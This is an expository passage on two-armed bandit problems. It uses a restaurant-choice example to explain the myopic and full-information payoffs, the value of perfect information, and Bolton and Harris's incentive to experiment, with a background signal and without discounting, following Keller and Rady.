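# The incentive to experiment in two-armed bandit problems: full-information payoff against myopic payoff

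## The safe arm, the risky arm and the value of knowing which is better

A two-armed bandit problem models repeated choice between two options, at least one of which the decision maker does not fully understand. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a machine with two levers and must repeatedly choose which one to pull. In the version considered here, the gambler already knows what one lever pays on average, and economists call that lever the safe arm. The gambler can learn the average payoff of the other lever, the risky arm, only by watching what it pays. Each pull of the risky arm therefore yields a payoff and some information about later payoffs.

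The economists Godfrey Keller and Sven Rady offer an everyday case. In Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, a consumer chooses between a familiar restaurant of known quality and a new restaurant of unknown quality. Suppose she eats out once a week and scores her dinners in points. The familiar restaurant averages 6. The new one averages either 2 or 8, and she does not know which. (Keller and Rady use these numbers in one of their illustrations, with 5 as a third possible quality.)

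The safe payoff s is the average payoff of the safe arm, here 6. The quality μ is the average payoff of the risky arm, here either 2 or 8. Her belief π is her current probability distribution over μ, and it starts as her prior. Because μ has only two possible values, the probability p that μ is 8 fully describes her belief.

### Learning, and stopping too early

Dinners at the same restaurant vary, so one visit does not show for certain whether it is good or bad. Suppose each dinner is either a success worth 10 points or a failure worth nothing. A good restaurant succeeds eight times in ten and a bad one twice in ten, so their average payoffs are 8 and 2 points.

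The diner updates her belief by Bayes' rule. She multiplies the probability of each quality by the chance of the observed result under that quality, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. If p is 0.5 and the first dinner succeeds, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the good restaurant and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the bad one, and p becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After a failure p becomes 0.2. Success and failure were equally likely beforehand, so the average of the two later beliefs is 0.5, the same as her initial belief. For any prior and any kind of evidence, the expected belief after an observation equals the belief before it.

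A myopic diner considers only tonight's dinner. She expects 8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p points from the new restaurant, which is more than the familiar restaurant's 6 only when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.7 she expects 6.2 and tries it. If the dinner fails, p drops to about 0.37, she expects only 4.2, and she goes back to the familiar restaurant. She learns nothing more about the new one there, so her belief stays at 0.37 and she never tries it again, although there is still more than one chance in three that she is giving up 2 points every week.

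A myopic diner who starts from p = 0.7 leaves the new restaurant the first time that failures outnumber successes. If the restaurant is good, the probability that this ever happens is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. If the prior is right, the new restaurant is good seven times in ten, so 0.7 × 0.25, or 17.5%, of myopic diners with this prior permanently leave a restaurant that is better than the one they return to.

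At p = 0.5 the myopic diner does not try the new restaurant, since she expects 5 points there and 6 at the old one. A single visit would lower her expected score by 1 point at that dinner. But with probability one half it would succeed, raising p to 0.8 and her expected score at the new restaurant to 6.8. If she then stayed with whichever place looked better, she would gain 0.4 points on average at every later dinner, so three later dinners would more than make up for the loss.

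A myopic player can get stuck on the safe arm forever only if playing it stops all learning. Keller and Rady give their players a background signal, which is free information about μ that arrives whatever they do. Their examples are restaurant guides and online recommender systems. With such a signal, even someone who always eats at the familiar restaurant eventually learns how good the other one is. Myopia then delays her move to the better restaurant but doesn't prevent it.

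### The myopic payoff and the full-information payoff

Two expected payoffs summarise what a belief implies for the choice between the arms. The first, the myopic payoff m(π), is what the player expects to earn per unit of time from the risky arm, given her current belief. It equals the mean of μ, which is 2 + 6p in the example.

The full-information payoff f(π) is what she expects to earn if someone tells her μ before she chooses. Told that μ is 8, she would take the risky arm and average 8. Told that it is 2, she would stay with the safe arm and average 6. She does not yet know which message she will hear, so she weighs the two by her present belief:

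f = 8p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 2p.

In general f(π) is the expected value of max{s, μ}. For a belief that puts probability π_ℓ on quality μ_ℓ, Keller and Rady write

m(π) = Σ π_ℓ μ_ℓ and f(π) = Σ π_ℓ max{s, μ_ℓ}.

An earlier version of the paper, Keller and Rady's *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2015), has the same definitions with integrals instead of sums, so they also cover beliefs over a continuous range of qualities.

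Since max{s, μ} is at least s and at least μ, f is at least s and at least m. Keller and Rady also assume that s lies strictly between the worst and the best possible quality. Otherwise one arm would be better whatever the value of μ, and knowing μ would not affect the choice.

### Three differences that look alike

A natural measure of the stakes of learning is the gap between what a player could earn if she knew which arm was better and what she can earn now. The latter could mean the safe payoff, the myopic payoff, or the larger of the two, and the gap behaves differently in each case.

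Take f − s. For any given quality, max{s, μ} − s equals μ − s if the risky arm is better and zero if it is not. Averaging over the belief,

f − s = E[max{μ − s, 0}].

The difference f − s is the expected gain from being able to switch to the risky arm when μ exceeds s. In the example, the risky arm yields 2 extra points with probability p, so f − s = 2p.

Replace the safe payoff by the myopic payoff and the average runs over the bad cases instead. For a given quality, max{s, μ} − μ equals s − μ if the risky arm is worse and zero otherwise, which gives

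f − m = E[max{s − μ, 0}].

This is the expected loss that a player committed to the risky arm would avoid by learning in time that μ is below s. In the example, she would avoid a loss of 4 points with probability 1 − p, so f − m = 4 − 4p.

The expected value of perfect information, f − max{s, m}, is the informed player's expected payoff minus that of an uninformed player who takes whichever arm currently looks better. It equals f − s when the safe arm looks better and f − m when the risky arm does, so it is always the smaller of the two differences.

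Subtracting one expression from the other removes f:

(f − m) − (f − s) = s − m.

The right-hand side, s − m, is the expected payoff per unit of time that the player gives up by using the risky arm when it looks worse. In that case, f − m exceeds f − s by this amount. The two are equal at the cut-off belief, where the player is indifferent between the arms on current payoffs. Once the risky arm looks better, s − m is negative and f − m is smaller than f − s.

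| Probability p of quality 8 | m | f | f − s | f − m | Value of perfect information | s − m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 7.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 5/6 | 7 | 7.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The diner becomes more optimistic further down the table. The gain f − s rises steadily from 0 to 2, while the avoidable loss f − m falls steadily from 4 to 0. The value of perfect information rises with f − s until p = 2/3, where it reaches 4/3, and then falls with f − m. Whether optimism widens "the gap" between the full-information payoff and what the player has now therefore depends on which of these three differences is meant. The literal gap between the full-information payoff and the myopic payoff is f − m, which shrinks throughout this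 example as optimism grows.

This is because f and m both rise with p, but m rises three times as fast. Each unit of extra probability that the restaurant is good adds 6 points to the expected payoff of a diner who is going there regardless, because she gets 8 instead of 2. It adds only 2 points for an informed diner, because she gets 8 instead of the 6 she would have had at the familiar place.

The two simpler differences, f − s and f − m, also measure regret. The player falls short of the full-information payoff by an average of f − s per unit of time while she uses the safe arm and f − m while she uses the risky arm. In Keller and Rady's model, each player wants to minimize the total of these shortfalls over an unlimited future.

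### Where the value of perfect information comes from

The idea belongs to statistical decision theory, which developed in the 1950s and 1960s around the question of how much evidence to collect before acting. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, traces the analysis of a choice between a sure payoff and an uncertain one to Robert Schlaifer's 1959 work and his 1961 book with Howard Raiffa. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, writes that Schlaifer had trained as a classical Greek scholar and began teaching statistics at Harvard Business School because its only statistician had retired. By this account, Schlaifer taught himself from the standard works and decided that the study of uncertainty had to be tied closely to business decisions.

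Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, treat the value of information together with opportunity loss, the amount by which an action's payoff falls short of the payoff of the best action for the true state of the world. In their terms, f − s is the expected opportunity loss of the safe arm and f − m is that of the risky arm. The value of perfect information is the expected opportunity loss of the arm that currently looks better.

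The best-known illustration of this idea comes from Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity for a fee. The most one should pay is the expected profit with the revelation minus the expected profit without it, and no real experiment on the same quantity can be worth more.

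In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract when its own cost could be anywhere between 0 and 1 and its rivals' lowest bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without further information, the best bid yields an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost would add 1/96, and knowing the rivals' lowest bid would add 27/96. The second piece of information is worth 27 times as much, though the range of uncertainty is only twice as wide, because the company can use it to decide whether it wins the contract. In the restaurant example, too, the value of information depends on how it affects the decision. At p = 0.95, the truth would change the diner's plans only one time in twenty, and knowing it is worth 0.2 points a dinner.

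The value of perfect information is an upper limit, so using it as an estimate can be misleading. Bickel describes an oil company that expects a well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, against nothing if it does not drill. Perfect information about the well is worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. Bickel's formula for imperfect information values the survey at about $0.83 million, which is well under half the value of perfect information and less than the survey's price. The diner's single test dinner is also worth much less than its upper limit. At p = 0.5 it is worth 0.4 points for each later dinner, while perfect information would be worth 1.

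Bickel also reports Mehrez and Stulman's 1982 result that, if the distribution of the uncertain payoff shifts up or down without changing shape, the value of perfect information is greatest where the decision maker is indifferent. This result does not strictly apply to the restaurant example, because raising p changes the shape of the belief. The value still peaks at the point of indifference, p = 2/3, because f − s rises with p, f − m falls, and the two are equal there.

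All of these comparisons assume risk neutrality, which also keeps the meaning of "value" simple. For a risk-averse person, the gain in expected utility from information and the highest price they would pay for it can diverge. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that the two measures rank sources of information the same way across different decisions only when utility is linear in money.

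### The incentive to experiment

Raiffa used to teach these problems as a tree with four moves. The decision maker picks an experiment, sees its result, picks an action, and then learns the true state. The experiment comes before the action and is paid for separately, like the $2 million seismic survey. In a bandit problem, the player tests the risky arm by using it, and she gives up s − m in payoff while she does.

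Bolton and Harris (2001), in *Strategic experimentation*, set the gain from knowing against that price, and Keller and Rady take over their definition. The incentive to experiment is

I(π) = (f(π) − s) / (s − m(π)) when m(π) < s,

and infinite otherwise. It is a ratio, where the three quantities above are differences. Its numerator is f − s, which equals the value of perfect information whenever the risky arm looks worse, and those are the only beliefs at which the ratio is finite. Once the risky arm looks at least as good as the safe one, using it costs nothing in current payoff, and the definition sets the incentive to infinity.

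At p = 1/3 the diner's incentive is 0.67/2, or one third. It rises to 1 at p = 1/2 and grows without limit as p approaches 2/3. Beliefs with the same value of perfect information can have very different incentives to experiment. That value is 0.4 at both p = 0.2 and p = 0.9, but the incentive is about 0.14 at p = 0.2 and infinite at p = 0.9. The ratio has no unit, so scoring dinners out of a hundred instead of ten would multiply all three differences by ten but leave I(π) unchanged.

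## A risky arm that is either good or bad

The diner's problem, in which the new restaurant is worth either 2 or 8 points, is an example of the case for which Bolton and Harris defined the incentive to experiment. They had studied groups of players with a good-or-bad risky arm in 1999, assuming that players discount the future. Dropping the discounting made the problem much easier, and they published that version as a chapter in a volume honouring the economist James Mirrlees. Library records date the volume to 2001, but later papers mostly cite the chapter as 2000. Keller and Rady repeat the chapter's main steps in their paper, and the derivation below follows their account, with the number of players set to one.

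Time runs continuously, and at each moment the player gives a share k of her time to the risky arm and the rest to the safe arm. A diner who visits the new restaurant every third week has k = 1/3. The risky arm pays μ per unit of time on average, plus Brownian noise, which is what many small independent shocks add up to. The size of the noise, σ, must be the same for a good arm and a bad one. Otherwise the player could tell at once whether the arm was good from how much its payoffs fluctuate, as Keller and Rady point out in the 2015 version of their paper. The dinners worth 10 or 0 points meet this condition because their standard deviation is 4 points at both a good restaurant and a bad one, so σ = 4 is the natural counterpart when a unit of time is one week.

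### Adding up the shortfall

A player who does not discount gives a dinner ten years from now the same weight as tonight's. Her total payoff over an unlimited future is then infinite under almost any plan, so she cannot use it to choose between plans. Her long-run average payoff per week is no better a guide, because it is the same whether she settles on the better restaurant after ten weeks or after ten years.

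Bolton and Harris instead compare the player at each moment with someone who knows μ, and add up the differences. With share k on the risky arm the player expects (1 − k)s + k·m(p), which falls short of the full-information payoff f by

f − s + k(s − m).

At p = 0.5 this shortfall is 1 + k points a week. The player chooses her strategy to minimise the expected total,

E ∫ [f(p_t) − s + k_t(s − m(p_t))] dt, from now to infinity.

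Economists call this the strong long-run average criterion, or sometimes the catching-up criterion. Keller and Rady trace it to Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on economic growth. It is the limit of the ordinary discounted criterion as the discount rate goes to zero, and the best strategies converge along with the payoffs.

Statisticians call this total cumulative Bayesian regret. After T weeks, this regret is T·f(p) minus the player's expected earnings. Because f is linear in p and the player's expected future belief equals her current belief, the expected value of f at any later date equals f today. The integral is therefore the limit of Bayesian regret as T grows, so the same strategy minimises both.

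Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, prefer discounted rewards to total regret, calling them more standard in economics. They object that total regret favours rules that are sure to learn the truth, or enough of it, and that the speed of learning and the reward lost along the way matter only in choosing among those rules. In the classical problem, a discounting player who behaves optimally always has some chance of settling on the worse arm for good, so her total regret is infinite.

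### Why some information must arrive free

The total is useful only if some strategy keeps it finite, and no strategy does if the risky arm is the only source of information. Suppose the arm is bad. If the player's total use of it grows without limit, so does the total shortfall, because she loses 4 points for every week's worth of use. If some run of poor results would hold her total use to a finite amount, a good arm could have produced the same run, though less often, and she would then lose 2 points a week for ever on the safe arm. The expected total is infinite either way. For example, 17.5% of the myopic diners who start from p = 0.7 wrongly give up on a good restaurant, which adds 0.35 points a week to the average shortfall indefinitely.

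The background signal removes this problem. Keller and Rady model it as an extra copy of the risky arm's payoff process, which the player can watch but not collect, running at a fraction k0 of full speed. With k0 = 0.2, a week of restaurant guides and reviews is as informative as a fifth of a dinner. Information about μ arrives at the rate k0 + k, which is never zero.

How fast the signal works is easiest to follow in the log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Write μ_H and μ_L for the good and the bad quality. If the arm is good, the log odds rise on average by at least

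k0(μ_H − μ_L)²/(2σ²)

per unit of time, and if it is bad they fall by at least as much. In the example this is 0.2 × 36/32 = 0.225 a week. Suppose the new restaurant is good and the diner starts from p = 0.5. After 20 weeks of reading reviews, without a single visit, she has an even chance of holding a belief above 0.989.

Keller and Rady use this convergence to show that the total shortfall is finite for every strategy they call reasonable. Such a strategy uses only the risky arm when the player is almost sure that it is good, and only the safe arm when she is almost sure that it is bad. A diner who ignores the free information and always eats at the familiar restaurant still has an infinite expected shortfall, since the new one may be better.

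Computer scientists have found the same divide in models without prior beliefs. *Bandits with Side Observations* (Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet, 2018) studies a player who repeatedly chooses among several arms and, with frequency ε, also sees the result of an arm without having to play it. The best achievable regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds when ε is zero, but for any positive ε a suitable algorithm keeps regret below a bound that does not depend on the number of rounds.

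### The equation for the best strategy

Let V(p) be the total shortfall that the player expects from belief p onwards if she plays optimally. V is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where she knows which arm is better, and it is positive and concave in between.

Over a short interval two things happen. The player incurs the current shortfall, f − s + k(s − m), and her belief moves a little. The expected change in her belief is zero, but on a dome-shaped curve random steps of this kind lower the expected height. Learning therefore reduces V on average. For one unit of information the expected change is

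GV(p) = [(μ_H − μ_L)²/(2σ²)] · p²(1 − p)² · V″(p),

where V″, the second derivative, measures the curvature and is negative. The factor p²(1 − p)² is there because new evidence moves an undecided player most and a nearly certain one hardly at all. Since watching two independent sources of the same kind doubles the variance of the belief's movement, the expected change in V per unit of time is simply (k0 + k)·GV(p).

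A best strategy has to be best from every later point onwards too. In continuous time this principle takes the form of a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which here reads

0 = min over k of { f − s + k(s − m) + (k0 + k)·GV(p) }.

(Keller and Rady write it as a maximum, with all signs reversed.) In words, when the player chooses the best share k, her shortfall now equals the reduction in future shortfall from learning. With any worse k, her shortfall now is larger than that reduction.

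At first sight the equation is little help, since the best k seems to depend on V, which is the thing to be found. The step that gets round this is a division. For every k the expression in braces is zero or more, and it is zero at the best k. Divide it by k0 + k, which is positive because of the background signal. Where the expression was zero it is still zero, and where it was positive it is still positive, so the same k is best:

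0 = min over k of { [f − s + k(s − m)]/(k0 + k) } + GV(p).

The term with V no longer contains k, and it drops out of the choice. The player only has to minimise

[f − s + k(s − m)]/(k0 + k),

her shortfall per unit of information. All three payoffs in it depend on nothing but her present belief.

The division works because the left-hand side is zero. If the player discounted, the left-hand side would contain the discount rate times the current value, and dividing that by k0 + k would make the choice depend on V again.

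### Buying information or waiting for it

At k = 0 the shortfall per unit of information is (f − s)/k0, and at k = 1 it is (f − m)/(1 + k0). To see that no share in between can do better, rewrite the expression so that k appears only once:

(s − m) + [(f − s) − k0(s − m)]/(k0 + k).

If the numerator of the fraction is positive, the player wants the largest possible denominator and sets k = 1. If it is negative she sets k = 0. If it is zero, every share gives the same result. She should therefore use the risky arm when

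f − s > k0(s − m),

and, whenever the risky arm looks worse, dividing by s − m gives

I(π) = (f − s)/(s − m) > k0.

This is where the ratio comes from. When the risky arm looks at least as good as the safe one, the inequality always holds, which is consistent with the infinite incentive in that case.

The rule can also be read as a comparison of two ways to get information. A player who uses the risky arm for a week gets one unit of information and gives up s − m in expected payoff. The background signal gives her the same unit while she uses the safe arm, but with k0 = 0.2 that takes five weeks. In each of those weeks she expects to fall short of the full-information payoff by f − s, for a total of (f − s)/k0. At p = 0.5, the diner expects to lose 1 point by visiting the new restaurant and 5 points by waiting, so she should visit.

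In the example f − s = 2p and s − m = 4 − 6p, so

I = 2p/(4 − 6p) = p/(2 − 3p).

Setting this equal to 0.2 gives p = 0.25. A diner with this background signal should try the new restaurant whenever she thinks it has more than one chance in four of being good, while a myopic diner requires two chances in three. At p = 0.5, the shortfall per unit of information is 1/0.2 = 5 on the safe arm and 2/1.2, or about 1.67, on the risky arm. At p = 0.25, it is 2.5 on both.

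The gap between the two players has a simple form in odds. A myopic player uses the risky arm when the odds that it is good, p/(1 − p), exceed (s − μ_L)/(μ_H − s), the possible loss divided by the possible gain. Here this is 4/2, or two to one. For the forward-looking player the rule I > k0 becomes

p/(1 − p) > [k0/(1 + k0)] · (s − μ_L)/(μ_H − s).

She multiplies the myopic threshold by k0/(1 + k0), the fraction of the information she receives while using the risky arm that would have arrived anyway. With k0 = 0.2, that fraction is one sixth, and her threshold is odds of one to three.

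The diner who started from p = 0.7 and had one bad dinner is now at about 0.37. The myopic diner left at this point, but the forward-looking one goes back. A second failure would take her to about 0.13 and she would stop. Her belief still moves after that, because she goes on reading reviews, and if it climbs back above 0.25 she returns. (With whole dinners instead of continuous time the cut-off of 0.25 is only approximate, since learning is then no longer exactly proportional to k0 + k.)

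### What the best strategy saves

Without discounting, the total shortfall also has an explicit formula. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, a computer science paper on rival platforms that learn from their users, takes it from Bolton and Harris. For one player, *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) gives the total as a weighted sum over all the beliefs q that she may pass through:

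V(p) = ∫ w(p, q) · R(q) dq, for q from 0 to 1,

where R(q) is the shortfall per unit of information at belief q. The weights are

w(p, q) = 2σ²p/[(μ_H − μ_L)² q²(1 − q)] for q above p,

w(p, q) = 2σ²(1 − p)/[(μ_H − μ_L)² q(1 − q)²] for q below p.

(The paper omits the 2 from the second weight, but solving the equation for V gives it in both.)

The weight w(p, q) measures how much information the player gains while her belief is near q, on the way from p to certainty. It does not depend on her strategy, because a given amount of evidence moves her belief in the same way whether it comes from guides over five weeks or from one dinner. She controls how much payoff she loses per unit of evidence at each belief. Her total loss is the sum of these losses with fixed weights, so she can minimise it one belief at a time. This is why her choice does not depend on V.

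With σ = 4 and a starting belief of 0.5, the formula gives these totals for the diner, in points over her whole future:

| Background signal k0 | Cut-off belief | Total shortfall, best strategy | Total shortfall, myopic player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 7.4 | 30.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 10.4 | 151.4 |

If reviews are as informative as a weekly dinner, there is little reason to experiment and the myopic diner loses almost nothing. As the signal weakens, her loss grows roughly in proportion to 1/k0, because she stays at the familiar restaurant and learns more and more slowly from reviews. The best strategy's total loss grows only with the logarithm of 1/k0, so each tenfold cut in an already weak signal adds about 4 points.

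Degenne and colleagues found the same two rates in their setting. An algorithm that always picks the arm with the best record so far, and uses its free observations on each arm in turn, has regret of order 1/ε. The best algorithms reduce this to order log(1/ε). Their player has no prior, and the unknown averages can take any value, so the agreement does not depend on there being only two possible qualities.

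The rule fails at k0 = 0. The incentive to experiment is positive at every belief above zero, so the diner would keep visiting the new restaurant as long as she thought it had any chance of being good. If it were bad, her belief would approach zero without reaching it, and she would go on losing 4 points a week. The total V is then infinite and its equation is meaningless, although the cut-off falls smoothly to zero as k0 goes to zero.

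### What the cut-off does not depend on

The noise σ appears in the weights but not in the rule. If dinners varied twice as much, every total in the table would be four times as large, but every cut-off would stay the same. More noise slows learning from visits and from reviews by the same factor, so it does not change which is the better source.

Keller and Rady extend this to payoffs that arrive in lumps, and they include a case in which the largest payoff is bad news. In the 2015 version of their example, lumps arrive at the same rate from a good arm and from a bad one, say once per unit of time, and take one of four sizes:

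| Size of the payoff | s − 10 | s − 5 | s + 5 | s + 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the arm is good | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | s + 1 |
| Probability if the arm is bad | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | s − 2 |

The possible loss is twice the possible gain, as it is for the diner, so the incentive to experiment is again p/(2 − 3p) and the cut-off at k0 = 0.2 is again 0.25. But the player's belief changes very differently. If she starts at p = 0.4 and receives s + 10, the highest possible payoff, she lowers her belief to about 0.18 and switches to the safe arm. If she receives s − 5, she raises it to 0.67 and stays with the risky arm.

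This result requires the arm's quality to stay constant. The 2015 paper also considers a risky arm that switches at random between good and bad, as a restaurant might when it changes its cook. The player's belief then drifts towards the long-run frequency of good spells even when she observes nothing. This drift adds a term that is not proportional to k0 + k, so dividing the equation by k0 + k leaves both k and V in it. The player can no longer choose an arm using only f, s and m.

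The rule would also fail if a unit of background information were not a perfect substitute for a unit of experience with the arm, as the derivation assumes it is. Reviews by people whose tastes differ from the diner's, for example, would not be a perfect substitute.

### One number for the mean and the variance

With the two possible qualities fixed, one belief is more optimistic than another exactly when its p is higher. Since p/(2 − 3p) rises with p up to p = 2/3, more optimism always means a stronger incentive to experiment in this case.

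The effect of precision is harder to isolate, because changing p changes both the mean of μ, 2 + 6p, and its variance, 36p(1 − p).

| p | Mean of μ | Variance of μ | Incentive to experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 6.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 8.64 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 8.64 | 3 |

The incentive does not always rise with the variance. Both rise between p = 0.25 and p = 0.5, but between 0.5 and 0.6 the variance falls while the incentive triples. The incentive is six times as large at p = 0.6 as at p = 0.4, although the variance is the same. The mean also changes in each comparison, so none of them isolates the effect of precision.

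An observation can also make a player's belief less precise. A diner at p = 0.2 has a variance of 5.76. If she tries the new restaurant and has a good dinner, p rises to 0.5 and the variance rises to 9. A bad dinner would cut the variance to about 2. The variance falls to about 4.2 on average, but almost a third of the time she ends up less certain.

One could change the variance while holding the mean fixed by changing the possible qualities. A restaurant worth 3 or 7 with equal probability has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, while one worth 2 or 8 with equal probability has the same mean and a variance of 9. This mean-preserving spread doubles the incentive to experiment from 0.5 to 1. But these are two different restaurants, because no evidence about a restaurant worth either 2 or 8 could lead the diner to believe that it is worth 3 or 7. Her uncertainty about one restaurant can vary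 while its expected quality stays the same only if it has at least three possible qualities.

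## A risky arm with several possible qualities

If a diner thinks a new restaurant is worth either 2 or 8 points, becoming more certain about it also changes how good a dinner she expects. If she thinks it could also be worth 5, she can become more certain while expecting an equally good dinner. Keller and Rady use these three values in their illustrations, but their model allows any finite list of qualities μ_0 < μ_1 < … < μ_L, as long as the safe payoff s lies between the lowest and the highest.

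Write π_0, π_1 and π_2 for her probabilities of 2, 5 and 8. The full-information payoff is the sum of max{s, μ} over the qualities, each weighted by its probability. With s = 6 she would stay at the familiar restaurant if told either 2 or 5, so

f = 6π_0 + 6π_1 + 8π_2 = 6 + 2π_2.

The new restaurant's expected payoff is m = 2π_0 + 5π_1 + 8π_2, and the incentive to experiment becomes

I = 2π_2/(4π_0 + π_1 − 2π_2).

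Of the three probabilities, only that of the best quality appears in the numerator, because she would change where she eats only if she learned that the quality was the best. All three affect the expected payoff she gives up by experimenting, which is in the denominator.

She still tries the new restaurant when I exceeds the background signal k0, but the cut-off is now a line of beliefs instead of a single number. With k0 = 0.2, she is indifferent wherever 12π_2 = 4π_0 + π_1. If she has ruled out the middling quality, the cut-off probability that the restaurant is good is 1/4, as before. If she has ruled out the bad quality instead, it is 1/13, because she loses only 1 point a week, not 4, if the restaurant disappoints.

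The rule for odds also carries over to any number of qualities. Multiplying out I > k0 gives

f − s > [k0/(1 + k0)] · (f − m).

With k0 = 0.2, the gain from being able to switch has to be more than one sixth of the avoidable loss.

A lower safe payoff both raises the gain from full information and reduces the expected loss from experimenting. Suppose a new restaurant has quality 2 with probability 0.5, quality 5 with probability 0.4 and quality 8 with probability 0.1. If the familiar restaurant is worth 6, the incentive to experiment is 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09. If it is worth 4, quality 5 is also better than the familiar restaurant, and the incentive is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

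### Payoffs that arrive smoothly or in lumps

Keller and Rady let the risky arm's payoffs follow a Lévy process. Cohen and Solan (2014), in *Bandit Problems with Lévy Processes*, describe this as the continuous-time counterpart of a random walk with independent and identically distributed steps. The arm's payoff next week does not depend on its payoff this week, and the distribution of payoffs is the same every week.

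In Keller and Rady's model such a process has up to three ingredients: a steady drift, Brownian noise around it, and lumps of random size that arrive at random moments. An arm with drift ρ that produces λ lumps per unit of time, of average size h, has quality

μ = ρ + λh.

A good arm and a bad one may differ in their drift and in the frequency and sizes of their lumps, but they must have the same noise σ, as in the two-quality case. Keller and Rady suggest thinking of the smooth part as news under "business as usual" and of the lumps as news in a crisis.

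Small movements in the payoff change the player's belief continuously, a lump makes it jump, and a period without lumps shifts it gradually towards the qualities that produce fewer lumps. The expected effect of a unit of information on her future shortfall, written GV in the two-quality case, is now a long sum with a term for each kind of learning.

The decision does not depend on the details of that sum. Giving the arm a share k of her time slows every kind of learning by the factor k, and the effects of independent sources add up, so the expected change in V is still (k0 + k)·GV, whatever the form of GV. The player can divide her equation by k0 + k as before, and her choice again depends only on s, m and f. These depend on the payoff process only through the possible average payoffs and their probabilities.

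The process does affect how fast the diner learns. In every row of the table below, the restaurant is worth either 2 or 8. For a diner who eats nowhere else, the last two columns show the average weekly change in the log odds that the restaurant is good, calculated with the formula in Keller and Rady's appendix.

| How the points arrive | If the restaurant is good | If it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly, with noise σ = 4 | +1.13 | −1.13 |
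| In lumps of 1 point, 8 or 2 times a week | +5.09 | −3.23 |
| In lumps of 10 points, 0.8 or 0.2 times a week | +0.51 | −0.32 |
| Smoothly at 2 a week; a good one adds a 6-point lump about once a week | certainty at the first lump | −1 |

She learns ten times as fast from small, frequent lumps as from large, rare ones with the same average. In the last row, a single lump proves the restaurant is good, since a bad one never produces any. Yet in all four cases the incentive at p = 0.5 is 1 and the cut-off at k0 = 0.2 is 0.25. The process changes only how long she takes to learn the restaurant's quality and how much she loses meanwhile. Calculating that loss requires solving the equation with GV in it, as Keller and Rady note in the 2015 version.

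With several qualities, standard theorems guarantee a well-defined path for the belief only if the share k changes gradually with the belief, and Keller and Rady restrict their players to strategies of that kind. A single player's best rule, however, jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Strictly speaking, she can only approach it, by raising k steeply over a narrow band of beliefs.

The rule is independent of the payoff process only if the player does not discount. Cohen and Solan solve the discounted problem for two qualities, without a background signal. In their solution, the threshold odds are the myopic odds multiplied by α/(1 + α), while the undiscounted rule multiplies them by k0/(1 + k0). The number α depends on the discount rate and the payoff process, and is higher when payoffs are less informative. Their solution also requires every lump to be good news, whereas Keller and Rady allow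 lumps that are bad news.

### More optimism, more incentive

When the risky arm has several possible qualities, one belief is more optimistic than another if, for every threshold, it assigns at least as much probability to qualities above that threshold. This ordering, called first-order stochastic dominance, extends the two-quality case, where optimism meant a higher p.

To see what it does to I, take any function g of the quality and write its expected value as a sum of steps:

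E[g(μ)] = g(μ_0) + Σ [g(μ_ℓ) − g(μ_{ℓ−1})] · Pr(μ ≥ μ_ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1, …, L.

If g never decreases, every difference in square brackets is zero or positive. A more optimistic belief raises or preserves every probability in the sum, so it cannot lower the expected value of g. Since max{s, μ} never decreases in μ, f cannot fall, and the numerator of I is at least as large as before. Taking g to be μ itself shows that m rises, so the denominator s − m shrinks. Greater optimism therefore never lowers the incentive, and it strictly raises it if the belief gives any weight to qualities above s. Once m reaches s, the incentive is infinite and remains so as the belief becomes more optimistic.

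A change in the probabilities can affect one part of the ratio without affecting the other. If qualities 2, 5 and 8 have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the incentive is 0.6/1 = 0.6. Moving 0.1 of probability from quality 2 to quality 5 lowers the cost to 0.7 and leaves f unchanged, so the incentive rises to 0.86. Moving 0.1 from quality 5 to quality 8 instead also lowers the cost to 0.7 but raises f, so the incentive rises to 1.14.

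A belief with a higher mean does not always give a stronger incentive to experiment. A diner who puts 0.9 on quality 5 and 0.1 on quality 8 expects 5.3 points, and her incentive is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A diner who is split evenly between 2 and 8 expects only 5 points but has an incentive of 1. Neither belief is more optimistic in the sense above, because the diner with the higher mean has the smaller chance of quality 8.

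### More uncertainty around the same mean

Isolating the effect of precision requires holding the mean fixed while spreading out the belief. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) proved that three definitions of "more variable" are equivalent for random variables with the same mean. The first is that the more variable distribution can be obtained from the other by shifting weight from the centre to the tails. The second is that it can be obtained by adding noise that averages zero at every value. The third is that everyone who dislikes risk prefers the less variable one. Such a change is usually called a mean-preserving spread.

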